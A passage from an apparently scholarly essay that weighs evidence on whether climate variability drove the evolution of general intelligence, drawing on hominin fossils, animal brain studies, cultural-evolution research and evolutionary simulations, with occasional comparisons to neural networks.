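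Potts and Faith have evidence that early migrants from Africa were already versatile. Pollen from the Nihewan Basin in northern China, where toolmakers lived from 1.66 million years ago, ranges from about 60% grassland and dry-country plants to nearly 100% woodland plants. A population that had merely followed the savanna out of Africa would not be expected there. Timmermann and colleagues likewise regard Eurasian *Homo erectus* as a flexible generalist. The disagreement is about whether this flexibility evolved in response to unstable African conditions, which can't be determined from the pollen.

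### Species turnover in other mammals

If variable climates drive evolution in general, they should also affect animals other than hominins. *Plio-Pleistocene environmental variability in Africa and its implications for mammalian evolution* (Cohen, Du and colleagues, 2022) looked for such effects in hoofed mammals and the elephant family, using 31 environmental records from 17 locations and fossils from 84 eastern African sites covering the past 3.75 million years.

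A species' first known fossil rarely comes from its first members, so Cohen and colleagues used a method from wildlife biology to correct for gaps in the record. Biologists estimate how many animals they are missing from how often they recapture marked ones. In the fossil version, each find counts as a capture. A species that disappears from the record and later returns must have existed in between, so these gaps help researchers estimate how often existing species go undetected. With that correction, Cohen and colleagues found no significant relationship between environmental variability and the rate at which species arose or died out, either across eastern Africa or within the Turkana Basin alone.

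This is weak evidence against the broad version of variability selection. The fossils could only be sorted into periods of 250,000 years, longer than most of Potts's stages, which left 14 data points for the region and 12 for Turkana. By the conventional formula, a correlation among 14 points must exceed about 0.52 to be significant, so a real correlation of that size would be missed about half the time. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the low statistical power and do not rule out an effect of shorter cycles. However, their average correlation was slightly negative, so the data show no hint of a positive effect.

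Even a decisive result about species turnover would not settle the case for cognition. Potts's original proposal was about adaptations that build up within a lineage. If individuals become better at handling change, their species may survive without splitting or dying out, and the turnover data would then show no event. Hominin brain growth seems to have happened largely within lineages. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) cites an analysis that attributes 64% to 88% of the growth to such change and the rest to some species replacing others. The positive evidence is weaker for the same reason, because the first appearances that Potts and Faith counted are also turnover events, and a new species might have a different jaw but no new mental ability.

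### Brain size in fossil *Homo*

Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021) ran a more relevant test in *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, comparing brain size with climate directly. They collected 166 estimates of brain size from fossils between about one million and 10,000 years old, and used a climate model to estimate the temperature, rainfall and plant growth at each fossil's place and date, and how much these conditions had varied over 10,000 years. They then tested whether climate helped to predict brain size after allowing for differences between Neanderthals, *Homo sapiens* and earlier *Homo*.

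People were larger in colder places, but temperature did not predict brain size. Brains were larger where rainfall had been steadier over the long term, the opposite of what Potts's hypothesis suggests. Will and colleagues suggest that an unreliable food supply may have eliminated populations whose brains needed too much energy. The effect of rainfall variability was small. A fossil's group accounted for 47% of the variation in brain size, and rainfall variability accounted for about another 5%.

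They also tested whether their method could recover known climate effects from artificial fossil data. The method had little power to detect effects of long-term variability, so the lack of a link between brain size and most of the variability measures is only weak evidence against one. The one link they did find also needs caution, because effects that reach significance in low-powered tests are often exaggerated and sometimes have the wrong sign.

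Will and colleagues' study doesn't support variability selection, but it doesn't refute it either, because it is an imperfect test of Potts's idea. Its 10,000-year window covers only half of a full wet–dry cycle. They tested whether people in variable places had larger brains at the time, whereas variability selection predicts larger or more flexible brains in lineages with a long history of change, wherever they later lived. The hypothesis was also mainly about the period before one million years ago, for which they considered the fossils and climate models too poor to test it.

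Ben‐Dor and Barkai's objections to the hypothesis are more theoretical. Brain size roughly doubled between early *Homo* and late *Homo sapiens*, and they argue that a fluctuating climate has no direction that could explain such a sustained increase. They add that every African mammal lived through the same fluctuations but none evolved in a similar way to humans, and that the hypothesis doesn't explain where the energy for a larger brain came from.

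Repeated climate reversals can keep favouring flexibility even if the climate ends where it began, which weakens the argument about direction. Flexibility should stop increasing once the lineage can cope with the swings it meets, unless the swings grow. Cohen and colleagues found that the swings began growing about 3.7 million years ago. But Ben‐Dor and Barkai cite a statistical analysis in which hominin brain size barely changed between 3.2 and 2.0 million years ago, so more than a million years of increasing variability apparently had little effect on the brain.

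The comparison with other mammals is harder to answer. Potts points to traits that hominins already had, such as upright walking and a varied diet. He may be right, but then those traits explain much of the result, and climate is only one condition among several. The energy objection shows that the hypothesis is incomplete rather than false, because it could be combined with a separate explanation of how hominins got more food.

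Ben‐Dor and Barkai defend a rival hypothesis, so they are not neutral judges. They argue that human hunters reduced the supply of large prey, which forced later generations to catch smaller and more elusive animals. Their criteria favour explanations like this, in which a lineage makes its own problem steadily harder. They do concede that, for some traits, climate variability is better measured than the cause they propose.

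### From dates to cognitive mechanisms

*Homo erectus* appeared in East Africa around 1.9 to 1.8 million years ago, with a brain more than 80% larger than that of *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the "Lucy" skeleton. Potts and Faith place this near the start of a long period of high variability. Maslin and colleagues point out that it was also a time of very large lakes and plentiful resources, with several hominin species living near Lake Turkana, so competition between them could have driven the change. The date fits selection by instability and selection by competition equally well. *Homo erectus* also had a different body size, shoulder and pattern of growth, so the coincidence with climate gives no reason to single out the brain.

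Dates are better at ruling out causes than at confirming them. A rise in variability that came after a new technology can't have caused it, at least in the same place. Chance would be a poor explanation if cores from many separate basins showed new tools following local instability by a similar interval, but two cores are too few to establish such a pattern.

Even a secure causal link would apply only to the trait preserved in the record. Skulls preserve brain volume, which does not reveal whether a larger brain was also a more general one. Stone tools are closer to behaviour, but people can learn a new technique from their neighbours without any genetic change. Neither kind of evidence can show whether a mind reused one process across many problems. For that, researchers need animals whose behaviour they can watch. Living species also provide many separate lineages instead of one.

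### Living birds and primates

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, a large brain helps an animal cope with change by altering its behaviour. In *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (2016), Ferran Sayol and colleagues compared more than 1,200 bird species. Species that lived with more variation in plant growth tended to have larger brains for their body size. The team thought larger brains probably evolved after birds moved into seasonal regions, but couldn't rule out the opposite order.

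A year later, Trevor Fristoe, Andrew Iwaniuk and Carlos Botero found evidence for that opposite order in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*. Populations of larger-brained birds were steadier when conditions varied. But when the team reconstructed the birds' evolutionary history, they found that larger brains had often evolved before species colonised variable habitats, and had helped them do so. This suggests that a large brain can be useful in a variable habitat without having evolved because of it. The same could be true of *Homo erectus* in northern China.

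In a 2019 study of 2,062 bird species, Fristoe and Botero found that some birds survive harsh, unpredictable winters with large brains, while others survive them with unusually small ones. The small-brained species have large bodies, eat food that is abundant but hard to digest, and reproduce quickly. Variability selection allows for such non-cognitive solutions in principle, and they have evidently evolved.

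A brain needs energy every day, including in the months when food is scarce, and studies of primates show this constraint especially clearly. Janneke van Woerden, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler reported in 2010 that lemurs and their relatives tend to have smaller brains where seasonality is stronger. In 2012 van Woerden and colleagues separated two effects in Old World monkeys and apes. Species whose energy intake varied more through the year had smaller brains, but species with larger brains kept their intake steadier than expected from the seasonality of their habitats, presumably by finding other food. Seasonality therefore makes a large brain both harder to sustain and more useful, and which effect is stronger depends on whether the animal can find enough food in the lean months. Ben‐Dor and Barkai raise the same question about energy in hominins.

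Comparing groups within one species removes most of the difference in brain size. *Environmental variability supports chimpanzee behavioural diversity* (Kalan et al., 2020) compared 144 wild chimpanzee communities. Chimpanzees showed a wider range of behaviours, including tool use, in more variable environments. Their range was also wider further from the areas where forest had survived the dry periods of the ice ages, which suggests that old as well as recent instability mattered. More than half of the behaviours were probably cultural. The study is good evidence that apes use their flexibility more fully in variable surroundings, but not that such surroundings made them more flexible by nature, because a chimpanzee from a stable forest might do the same things if it grew up elsewhere.

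### Social and ecological models of brain size

There are strong alternatives to climate as an explanation of the human brain. The best known is the social brain hypothesis, associated with the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, which holds that primates needed larger brains to keep track of allies and rivals in larger groups. It also offers a reason for brains to keep growing. If everyone becomes better at managing relationships, groups can become larger and more complicated, so each individual needs to be better still. The early evidence for the hypothesis was a correlation between group size and the relative size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

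That correlation has not held up well. Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham used a larger sample of primates in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size while several measures of social life did not. Lauren Powell, Karin Isler and Robert Barton also found more support for ecological factors such as diet and the size of an animal's range. But their results changed between two datasets even when the species and variables were the same, and they doubted that anyone could reliably infer the causes of brain evolution from such correlations. Their warning applies equally to the studies of seasonality. The problem is worse for extinct hominins. Ben‐Dor and Barkai point out that researchers have estimated hominin group size from brain size, so they can't use it as independent evidence of why the brain grew.

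In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, published in 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried to identify causes, not just correlations. They built a mathematical model in which an individual divides its energy between brain, body and reproduction as it grows. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, but it supports skills that bring in more. The individual may use those skills alone against nature, with partners against nature, against other individuals, or with its group against other groups. They varied the mix of these challenges and looked for one that would produce a brain and body of human size.

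The best match was 60% individual ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones and 10% competition between groups. Competition between individuals seemed unimportant. Cooperation on its own tended to reduce brain size, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills and save the effort of acquiring their own. Social life therefore contributes to the result, but is not the main factor, as it is in the social brain hypothesis.

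These percentages are the settings that reproduced the human outcome, not measurements of how ancient people spent their time. A model with different assumptions about skill and energy could give a different mixture. The result also does not support variability selection, because "ecological" here means that food is hard to obtain, and food can be hard to obtain in the same way for a million years. Brain growth in the model also depended on extra skill continuing to bring in extra energy, which González-Forero and Gardner thought culture might have made possible.

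*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) extends the model to follow evolution over time and reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. Selection in the new version acts on brain size only indirectly. It favours fertility, and the brain grows because its size becomes genetically linked to fertility during development. The link arises when individuals face a difficult environment and can apparently draw on knowledge that accumulates over generations. If this is right, most climatic and social explanations are wrong to assume that the brain tripled in size because each increase was useful in itself.

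## The cognitive niche and the role of culture

An unchanging environment can still favor intelligence if it contains many problems that thinking can solve. John Tooby and Irven DeVore built an account of human evolution on this idea in 1987 and coined the term "cognitive niche". Pinker (2010) developed their account in *The cognitive niche* to answer a puzzle raised by Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin. Wallace believed that a capacity for abstract thought was no use to hunter-gatherers, so he could not see how selection had produced it, and he concluded that a higher intelligence must have intervened.

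### Slow defences and quick inventions

Almost everything animals eat, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that is harmed by losing it. Prey evolve speed, stealth and armour, and plants evolve poisons. The animals that eat them evolve countermeasures, such as greater speed or a liver that breaks down the poison. Each step takes many generations. Pinker argues that people escaped this limit because they can devise a trap, or a way to soak the toxins out of a plant, within one lifetime and adjust it when it fails, while the plants and animals they eat can respond only by evolving.

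His main example is an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon observed among the Yanomamö. Armadillos shelter in burrows that can run for many yards and have several entrances. Hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the cloud of insects at its mouth. They light material from old termite nests there, because it burns slowly and gives off heavy smoke, and seal the other entrances when smoke comes out of them. On this hunt, the men dug several holes and missed the animal each time. One of them then knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot through the ground. He broke off the vine at the entrance and laid it along the surface to mark the distance, and they dug straight down to the armadillo. Part of this method was traditional, and the men improvised the rest.

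In this theory, the pressure towards intelligence comes from the supply of exploitable problems, so it does not require an unstable climate. Pinker considers this an advantage, because no particular change in climate is likely to have lasted through the millions of years in which the human brain grew.

In a stable environment, however, selection can favour an inborn solution to any problem that stays the same for long enough, as the fruit-fly experiments suggest. The cognitive niche avoids this only if there are too many defences, in too many local combinations, for selection to produce a separate response to each, or if prey evolve a way round any fixed response. Variety therefore still matters, but the varied problems exist at the same time. A network trained on mixed text is in a situation closer to this than to Potts's long wet and dry phases.

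The theory is weaker on timing. If every ecosystem offers this opportunity, something else must explain why only one lineage took it so far. Pinker suggests that hominins already ate meat, lived in groups, and had grasping hands freed by walking upright. He admits the question may have no precise answer, because there is only one human species to study. He also cites comparisons that link intelligence with group size across species, but that evidence has since become less secure.

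### Know-how, language and cooperation

Pinker explains the growth of intelligence as a feedback between know-how, language and cooperation. Language makes know-how easier to acquire, because a learner need not repeat other people's mistakes and lucky accidents. It also makes know-how more valuable, because the owner can trade it. Exchanges of favours work best when the giver loses little and the receiver gains a lot. Advice suits such exchanges well, since someone who teaches fishing can still fish. Language in turn depends on cooperation, because there is little to gain from telling an enemy something useful. An improvement in any of these abilities therefore increases the benefit of improving the others.

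The length of human life may be part of the same feedback loop. Pinker cites data showing that hunter-gatherer men consume more calories than they produce until age 18. Their output peaks at 32, stays high until 45 and then declines gradually until 65. Such a long period of learning is worthwhile only if many productive years follow it.

Feedback of this kind would give evolution the sustained direction that critics say climate explanations lack. *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction* suggests that feedback between habitats, brains and cognitive abilities may have accelerated human evolution, which seems remarkably fast if external environmental change was its only cause.

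But cooperation can also reduce the need for intelligence. Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) point out in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* that group living creates some kinds of uncertainty and removes others. Cooperation also tended to reduce brain size in González-Forero and Gardner's model. Pinker's feedback works only if people with skilled partners still benefit enough from their own skill, and he doesn't estimate that benefit.

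He does propose a genetic test. If the theory is right, many genes that mainly affect intelligence, language or social behaviour should show signs of selection in the human lineage. Such signs would count against the idea that a single large mutation produced the human mind, but they would not favour the cognitive niche over variability selection, which could also have acted on genes for intelligence.

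### Abstract thought as borrowed physical reasoning

This does not yet answer Wallace, because it explains how people outwit an armadillo but not how they do algebra. Pinker argues that people reuse their reasoning about physical things for abstract subjects, a process he calls metaphorical abstraction. For example, English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, but they also use "went" when nothing moves through space, as when a light went from green to red or a meeting went from three o'clock to four.

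The reuse helps because some inferences carry over. An object that moves to a new place is now there and was not before, just as a book that Michael gives Lisa is now hers and was not before. Reasoning about force also carries over to causes in general. Someone who understands that a door would have stayed shut if nobody had pushed it can also understand that Lisa would have been rude if Michael had not insisted that she be polite. Pinker compares position in space to the value of a variable, and force to whatever changes that value. He regards these as the basic elements of scientific thinking.

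Pinker's best evidence that the expressions are more than memorised idioms comes from children's mistakes, such as a child asking for some reading "behind the dinner". The child cannot have copied this from an adult and seems to have extended a word for space to time. Experiments also show that simple spatial reasoning interferes with thinking about time and possession, which suggests that all three share some mental machinery.

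Pinker thinks people find it difficult to reuse concepts of physical things for abstract subjects. Without schooling, they tend to hold a medieval theory of motion, and in most times and places they have had exact words for few numbers beyond two. This supports his view that natural selection produced abstract thought only as a by-product. But his account still requires a general ability, because people have to notice that an inheritance resembles a moving object in the relevant respect, and find similar resemblances in subjects that no ancestor encountered.

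### Specialised parts or a general reasoner

Cosmides and Tooby (2001), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, distinguish two meanings of intelligence. Dedicated intelligence is good design for a particular set of problems that recurred in a species' past. For example, a desert ant that has wandered in search of food can walk straight home because it keeps track of its direction and distance from the nest. Improvisational intelligence includes components designed to exploit temporary or new local conditions, as the man with the vine did.

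They argue that most human thought depends on dedicated intelligence. Their main reason is that different problems have different standards of success. For example, a woman whose only standards were those for choosing food would choose a pizza as a mate. Specialised programs can also contain useful assumptions about the world. Human colour vision has built-in assumptions about light that let it correct for the changes in daylight between noon and sunset, so a banana looks yellow at both times. The same assumptions make it fail under the sodium lamps in car parks, which did not exist when it evolved.

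Improvisation is harder to explain, because natural selection cannot adapt a species in advance to new problems. Cosmides and Tooby propose that people escaped an apparent choice of "general ineptitude or narrow competences" by combining a growing number of specialised programs within a larger system, which they call a scope syntax. This system regulates how the programs use information that is true only in certain circumstances. For example, a hunter has to use the fact that one burrow has three entrances without concluding that all burrows do.

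Combining specialized mechanisms would give breadth, but a machine with separate tables for sums and capital cities would also have breadth, without being able to improvise. In Cosmides and Tooby's proposal, the scope syntax makes improvisation possible, and it would have to work with information on any subject. They therefore keep a general-purpose component, although it is much smaller than the blank slate they reject.

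Language is the best-known candidate for a specialised part. Pinker, in *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche*, points to deaf communities in Nicaragua, where a complex sign language emerged in little more than a decade and children were its most fluent users. He also cites disorders that damage grammar more than general intelligence, and others that do the reverse. He argued too that neural networks and other general-purpose algorithms had failed to reproduce the complexity of human language. That argument is now out of date, because language models learn grammar without a component designed for it. They show that a general learner can acquire a language, but they need far more words than a child hears, so they don't show that children learn the same way.

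Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, accept that specialised programs are the best response to stable, recurring problems. They also accept the standard objection that a blank-slate mind, with no built-in goals, could not tell which of its countless possible actions were relevant. But they think motives are enough to solve this. A child can tell from hunger that there is a problem and when it is over, but not how to solve it. The child can cry, copy someone else, repeat what worked yesterday or make a plan. Every generation needs food, even if the ways of getting it change, so selection can favour any mechanism that finds new ways.

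This directly addresses the puzzle about novelty. It resembles retargetable search, because hunger, fear and ambition supply different goals and the same planning ability serves them all. Chiappe and MacDonald identify that ability with reasoning by analogy and with working memory, the part of the mind that holds and manipulates information during a task.

Chiappe and MacDonald use the raven as their animal example. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string, and some ravens got it by repeatedly pulling up a length of string with the beak and holding it down with a foot. Heinrich thought they had worked out the sequence in advance, because the solution came suddenly, without gradual trial and error. A simpler possible explanation is that each pull brings the meat visibly closer, so a bird might just continue an action that seems to be working. Chiappe and MacDonald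 also rely on Potts's climate evidence, which later studies have not strengthened much, but their argument about motives does not depend on that evidence.

The two sides of this dispute may disagree less than they seem to. Selection on recurring problems alone could have favoured a general ability, if problems that look new share abstract relations with old ones. The relation "this blocks that", for example, applies to a stone in a burrow and to a rival in a quarrel. An ability to use such relations would have helped every generation and would also work on problems no one had met before.

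Another proposal is that selection favoured brains whose design was easy to modify. Many single-celled organisms make more enzymes than they need in any one environment, so many different sets of enzymes can do the same chemical job. Mutations can therefore alter the system without breaking it, and sometimes produce something useful. A brain might likewise contain a large stock of mental tools that it can connect in many ways, and evolution, individual learning and culture could each improve these connections. This would help explain why people often recover abilities after brain damage, but other accounts can explain that too. Spare brain tissue also uses energy every day, while part of the benefit would go to distant descendants, as it did in the bacterial experiment. Selection might therefore remove the spare parts before they became useful.

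These disagreements affect what a network should be compared with. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, a network with many narrow mechanisms and some way to coordinate them could resemble human intelligence more closely than a network with a single universal reasoner.

### Surviving in the Arctic

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) reject the idea that people live in so many habitats because individuals are clever, which both sides of this dispute tend to assume. They agree that people are probably better at causal reasoning than chimpanzees, but argue that no one is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat.

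"The Cultural Niche" describes what the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada needed to know to survive a winter in which monthly temperatures averaged between −25 and −35 °C. The best parkas used caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. Women sewed waterproof boots with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. A snow house with a long, low entrance and a lining of skins could reach 10 to 20 °C inside while its walls stayed near freezing. There was no wood to burn, so people carved lamps from soapstone and fuelled them with seal fat. To catch seals, hunters found breathing holes in the ice and waited beside them, sometimes for hours, until a tethered piece of down moved, signalling that a seal had come up to breathe.

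In 1846 the British explorer Sir John Franklin and his men became trapped in the ice at King William Island, in the middle of this region. They had a three-year supply of food, a large library, and two years to learn how to live there. All of them died, although the Netsilik, a Central Inuit people, had lived on the island for centuries. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, he learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dogs, and his crew survived. The comparison suggests that survival there depended on local knowledge, but it is imperfect because scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning also weakened Franklin's men.

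A stronger case comes from the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members. The survivors lost the ability to make kayaks, bows and arrows, and the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. They remembered that these things had existed but could not recreate them, and their numbers fell. In about 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and the population grew again. They had failed to reinvent the tools for about 40 years, even though they were as intelligent as their grandparents, knew the country and had strong reasons to try.

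People can also benefit from a practice they don't understand. Women in Fiji avoid certain fish during pregnancy and breastfeeding, which reduces the risk of poisoning from toxins in the fish. The women share these taboos but give quite different reasons for them.

### Why copying is not enough

Defenders of the cognitive niche include social learning in their theory. They say it lets many people benefit from the effort that went into each discovery. Boyd and colleagues reply that a population does not become better adapted just because copying takes little effort.

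A simple version of their argument supposes that the right behaviour is worth 10 units of fitness and that working it out costs 2, so people who work it out get 8. Conditions change in 5% of generations, and the old behaviour is then worth nothing. The first imitators copy people who worked out the answer one generation earlier. They are right 95% of the time and avoid the cost, so they average 9.5 and become more common. As they do so, they increasingly copy other imitators, whose information may be many generations out of date. If *p* is the proportion of imitators, the long-run probability *q* that an imitator is right is

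*q* = 0.95(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − 0.95*p*)

Imitation stops spreading when *q* falls to 0.8, because imitators then average 8 as well. This happens when about 79% of people imitate. The population is then no better off than if nobody copied.

Copying helps the population only if it also improves the information being copied. Boyd and colleagues suggest that people may work things out for themselves when this is easy and copy when it is hard. They may also make small improvements to what they copy, which is easier than designing a good bow from scratch. Or they may copy whoever is most successful. A hunter who imitates every feature of the best archer's bow will get the important one, even if he can't tell which it is.

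Pinker also writes that people build on one another's discoveries, so he and Boyd's group agree that knowledge accumulates. They disagree about how much anyone needs to understand for this to happen. The history of the Greenland kayak gives some support to both sides, because its rudder came from reasoning and partly by accident. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to keep his kayak steady while he aimed a gun, so he fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder. It did not work very well. Younger hunters copied it badly, hid their crude versions below the waterline out of embarrassment, and found that these worked better.

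### The wheel experiment

Boyd also co-authored a 2019 experimental study that tested whether a device could improve while its users' understanding did not. The device was a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each of its four spokes had a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gave 20,736 possible arrangements. The wheel's speed depended on how easily it spun, which improved with weights near the axle, and on its initial push, which could improve with weights placed high or forward at the start. The best design is a compromise between the two.

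The participants were students in Lille, France, organised into 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts to make the wheel faster and was paid partly by results. Everyone after the first person in a chain saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. After their own attempts, participants predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, or whether there would be no difference.

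The average wheel speed on a participant's last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first person in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth. This was roughly 70% of the possible improvement, since the maximum was about 154. There was no detectable gain in understanding, with an average score of 4.60 out of 10 for the first person and 4.47 for the fifth.

People in another 14 chains could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. Their wheels improved at about the same rate, and their understanding barely changed. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 15 received one about weights near the axle, 17 received one about the initial push, only 6 received one that covered both, and 18 received an irrelevant one. People who received half of the explanation understood that half better and the other half worse, apparently because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

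The experiment shows that a technology can improve without any improvement in understanding, but not that understanding is unnecessary. Guessing among three answers would give a score of about 3.3, so participants understood something from the start. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the researcher Olivier Morin praises the study but says that imperfect causal understanding is not the same as none. He notes that participants did not adjust the weights at random and avoided changes that would have slowed the wheel. The experimenters accept that intelligence plays some part, and the article reports that they think cognitive and cultural explanations probably lie on a continuum.

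The result for understanding is also less precise than the averages suggest. The 95% interval for the change per generation ran from a loss of 0.34 points to a gain of 0.25, so a gain of as much as one point over a chain remains plausible. The task also suited gradual improvement because participants received an exact speed after every attempt, whereas a hunter testing a new harpoon gets much less reliable feedback. Participants were also given the wheel and only had to adjust it, and invention may need more causal reasoning than adjustment.

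### Populations and individual minds

If human populations gradually found many of the methods they needed to live in new habitats, their spread from the tropics to the Arctic is weaker evidence that each person has a general mechanism for solving new problems. Some people still had to make the improvements, but any one person needed only to learn the local methods and occasionally change something. Premise 1 is about what selection produced in individuals, so the range of habitats humans live in cannot establish it.

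*The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that advanced human cognition is a consequence of selection for passing on culture efficiently, whereas most accounts treat advanced cognition as the cause of culture. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* outlines a related view, in which small changes in an ape-like mind's social tolerance, attention, working memory and self-control let people rely more on one another for information. They then built surroundings that made learning easier, which favoured further changes. On this view, abilities such as reading and mathematics depend on those surroundings as well as on the brain.

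Learning from others could be a general-purpose mechanism, since a child can use it to learn to sew, hunt seals or follow a food taboo. Boyd and colleagues describe experiments in which an adult opens a puzzle box using some unnecessary actions. Children copy every action, while chimpanzees mostly skip the unnecessary ones and get the reward more efficiently. Copying everything looks less intelligent, but it lets children learn techniques whose purpose they can't see. Social learning and reasoning out new solutions are different kinds of generality, and surviving in many habitats is evidence of both.

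## Evolved and trained agents in varied simulated worlds

In a simulation, researchers can vary the climate and keep everything else the same, which the fossil record does not allow. They can also build environments that share rules or have nothing in common, and test whether variety alone makes a population or a network more general. But the results depend on the assumptions they build in, especially how large a disadvantage they give generalists.

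### Simulated climates

The archaeologist Matt Grove published a simple model of this kind in 2014. Each simulated individual has two genes. One sets the conditions it prefers, μ, and the other sets how wide a range of conditions it tolerates, σ. If the current state of the environment is *E*, the individual's fitness is

fitness = e^(−(*E* − μ)² ÷ 2σ²) ÷ (σ√(2π))

This fitness function is the bell curve from statistics. The area under it is always one, so a wider curve has a lower peak. In its preferred conditions, a specialist with σ = 0.5 has a fitness of 0.80, while a generalist with σ = 2 has a fitness of 0.20. Two units away from those conditions, the specialist's fitness falls to about 0.0003 and the generalist's to 0.12. In Grove's runs, tolerance evolved while the climate varied and disappeared when it was stable.

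His climates followed regular patterns. Grove, Borg and Polack (2020), in *Coloured noise time series as appropriate models for environmental variation*, replaced them with random series. These ranged from white noise, in which each value is independent of the one before, through pink noise to red noise, in which the values drift, so each is close to the last. The team scaled every series to the same variance, so that only the order of the variation in time differed. In each round, the program removed the least fit 500 of 1,000 individuals and replaced them with slightly mutated copies of the others.

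White noise produced the most tolerant populations and red noise the least tolerant. In red noise, populations' preferred conditions followed the environment through the genetic tracking described earlier, and specialists did well. Lineages could not follow white noise, so individuals evolved to prefer average conditions and tolerate a wide range around them. With faster mutation or shorter generations, however, populations could track even white noise, and tolerance fell. Grove and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why animals with long generations tend to have larger brains.

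They regard their results as fully consistent with Potts's hypothesis. But this depends on treating climatic variability as roughly white noise, after removing long trends and recognised cycles. The removed cycles include the orbital ones that Potts and Faith used to date their periods of high variability. A wet phase lasting 400 generations is much more like red noise to the population living through it, and red noise favours specialists in this model. The simulation therefore supports variability selection when change is fast and irregular, but makes the timescale objection to variability selection under slower change look stronger.

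In *Plasticity and Evolvability Under Environmental Variability*, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2022) simulated a similar population living across multiple niches. Up to 100 niches lie in a line from south to north, each with slightly richer conditions than the one to its south. An individual can reproduce in every niche whose conditions are within 2σ of its preference, and it competes only with the others there. A third gene sets the mutation rate, so a population can also evolve to change faster.

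In a stable climate with one niche, tolerance shrank to almost nothing, as Grove had found. With many poor niches, tolerance stayed high even though the climate was stable, because a tolerant individual could reproduce in several places, which made up for its lower fitness in each. The effect disappeared in rich environments or when the whole population competed in a single pool. Variety in space can therefore sustain generalists in a stable climate. This result fits the cognitive niche, where varied problems exist at the same time, better than it fits variability selection.

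When the climate varied too much, populations died out instead of becoming general. In climates that rose and fell in regular waves, populations survived waves of amplitude 0.2 at any speed, but only slow waves of amplitude 1. Rapid waves of amplitude 8 wiped them out. With 100 niches, a population could survive amplitude-8 waves if each took 750 generations, and both its tolerance and its mutation rate rose at every transition. In randomly fluctuating climates, populations with a single niche always died out.

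In both models, however, a generalist is only an individual with a wide bell curve. It gathers no information and never changes what it does, so the models can show when broad tolerance spreads but not when a population would evolve to solve problems.

### Goals that change but share their parts

Nadav Kashtan, Uri Alon and their colleagues gave evolution problems to solve. They evolved logic circuits, which take several inputs of 0 or 1 and produce a single output of 0 or 1. The circuits consisted of simple components called NAND gates, which output 0 only when both of their inputs are 1. A circuit's fitness was the fraction of all possible inputs for which it gave the right answer. One goal was

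(*x* XOR *y*) OR (*w* XOR *z*)

In one experiment, simulated circuits evolved to output 1 if *x* differed from *y* or if *w* differed from *z*. When this goal stayed fixed, the evolved circuits had no clear parts, even though the goal consists of two separate comparisons. In other runs the goal changed every 20 generations, so that the circuits had to detect, for example, whether *x* and *y* were the same instead of different. These are called modularly varying goals, because each one combines the same or similar sub-goals in a new way. Circuits that evolved under them had a separate module for each sub-goal, and could usually switch between goals with one or two mutations.

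Changing the goal could also make evolution faster. *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (Kashtan, Noor and Alon, 2007) compared how many generations random populations needed to reach a goal. Variation sometimes greatly reduced the number, modular variation reduced it most, and the gain was larger for harder goals. Kashtan and colleagues suggest that changing the goal pushes a population off a local peak, a design that no small change can improve even though better designs exist.

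In a follow-up study, *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) tested whether such populations were better prepared for goals they had never met. They mixed equal numbers of individuals from fixed-goal and varied-goal populations, set a new goal, and recorded whose descendants took over. When the new goal rearranged familiar sub-goals, the varied-goal lineage won about 75% of the runs with circuits and about 68% with simulated RNA molecules, which had to fold into a given shape. When one sub-goal was entirely new, the varied-goal lineage won about 70% of the circuit runs but had no significant advantage with RNA. On goals chosen at random, each lineage won about half the time.

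The advantage of varied goals was therefore limited to new goals with the same structure as the old ones. For the circuits, these were goals that combine *x* with *y* and *w* with *z*, then combine the two results. Only 520 of the 65,536 possible functions of four inputs, less than 1%, have this form.

Parter and colleagues also alternated between random goals with no shared parts, which usually left the population with no good design for either. Some unrelated pairs happened to have solutions only a few mutations apart. Populations could learn to switch quickly between these goals but adapted poorly to new ones, so variety without shared structure produced memory at best, not generalisation. The flexible designs used more gates than necessary, and if the goal stopped changing while there was even slight selection for smaller circuits, they lost much of their flexibility within a few tens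 of generations.

Varied goals may not be necessary for modules to evolve. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) selected networks for performing well and having few connections. This alone made the networks more modular and better at adapting to new environments. Varied goals are not always sufficient either. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulations of hosts and parasites in which the target alternated as a whole. Modularity did not increase under any setting, nor when only half the genes took part.

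### Evolved development that generalises

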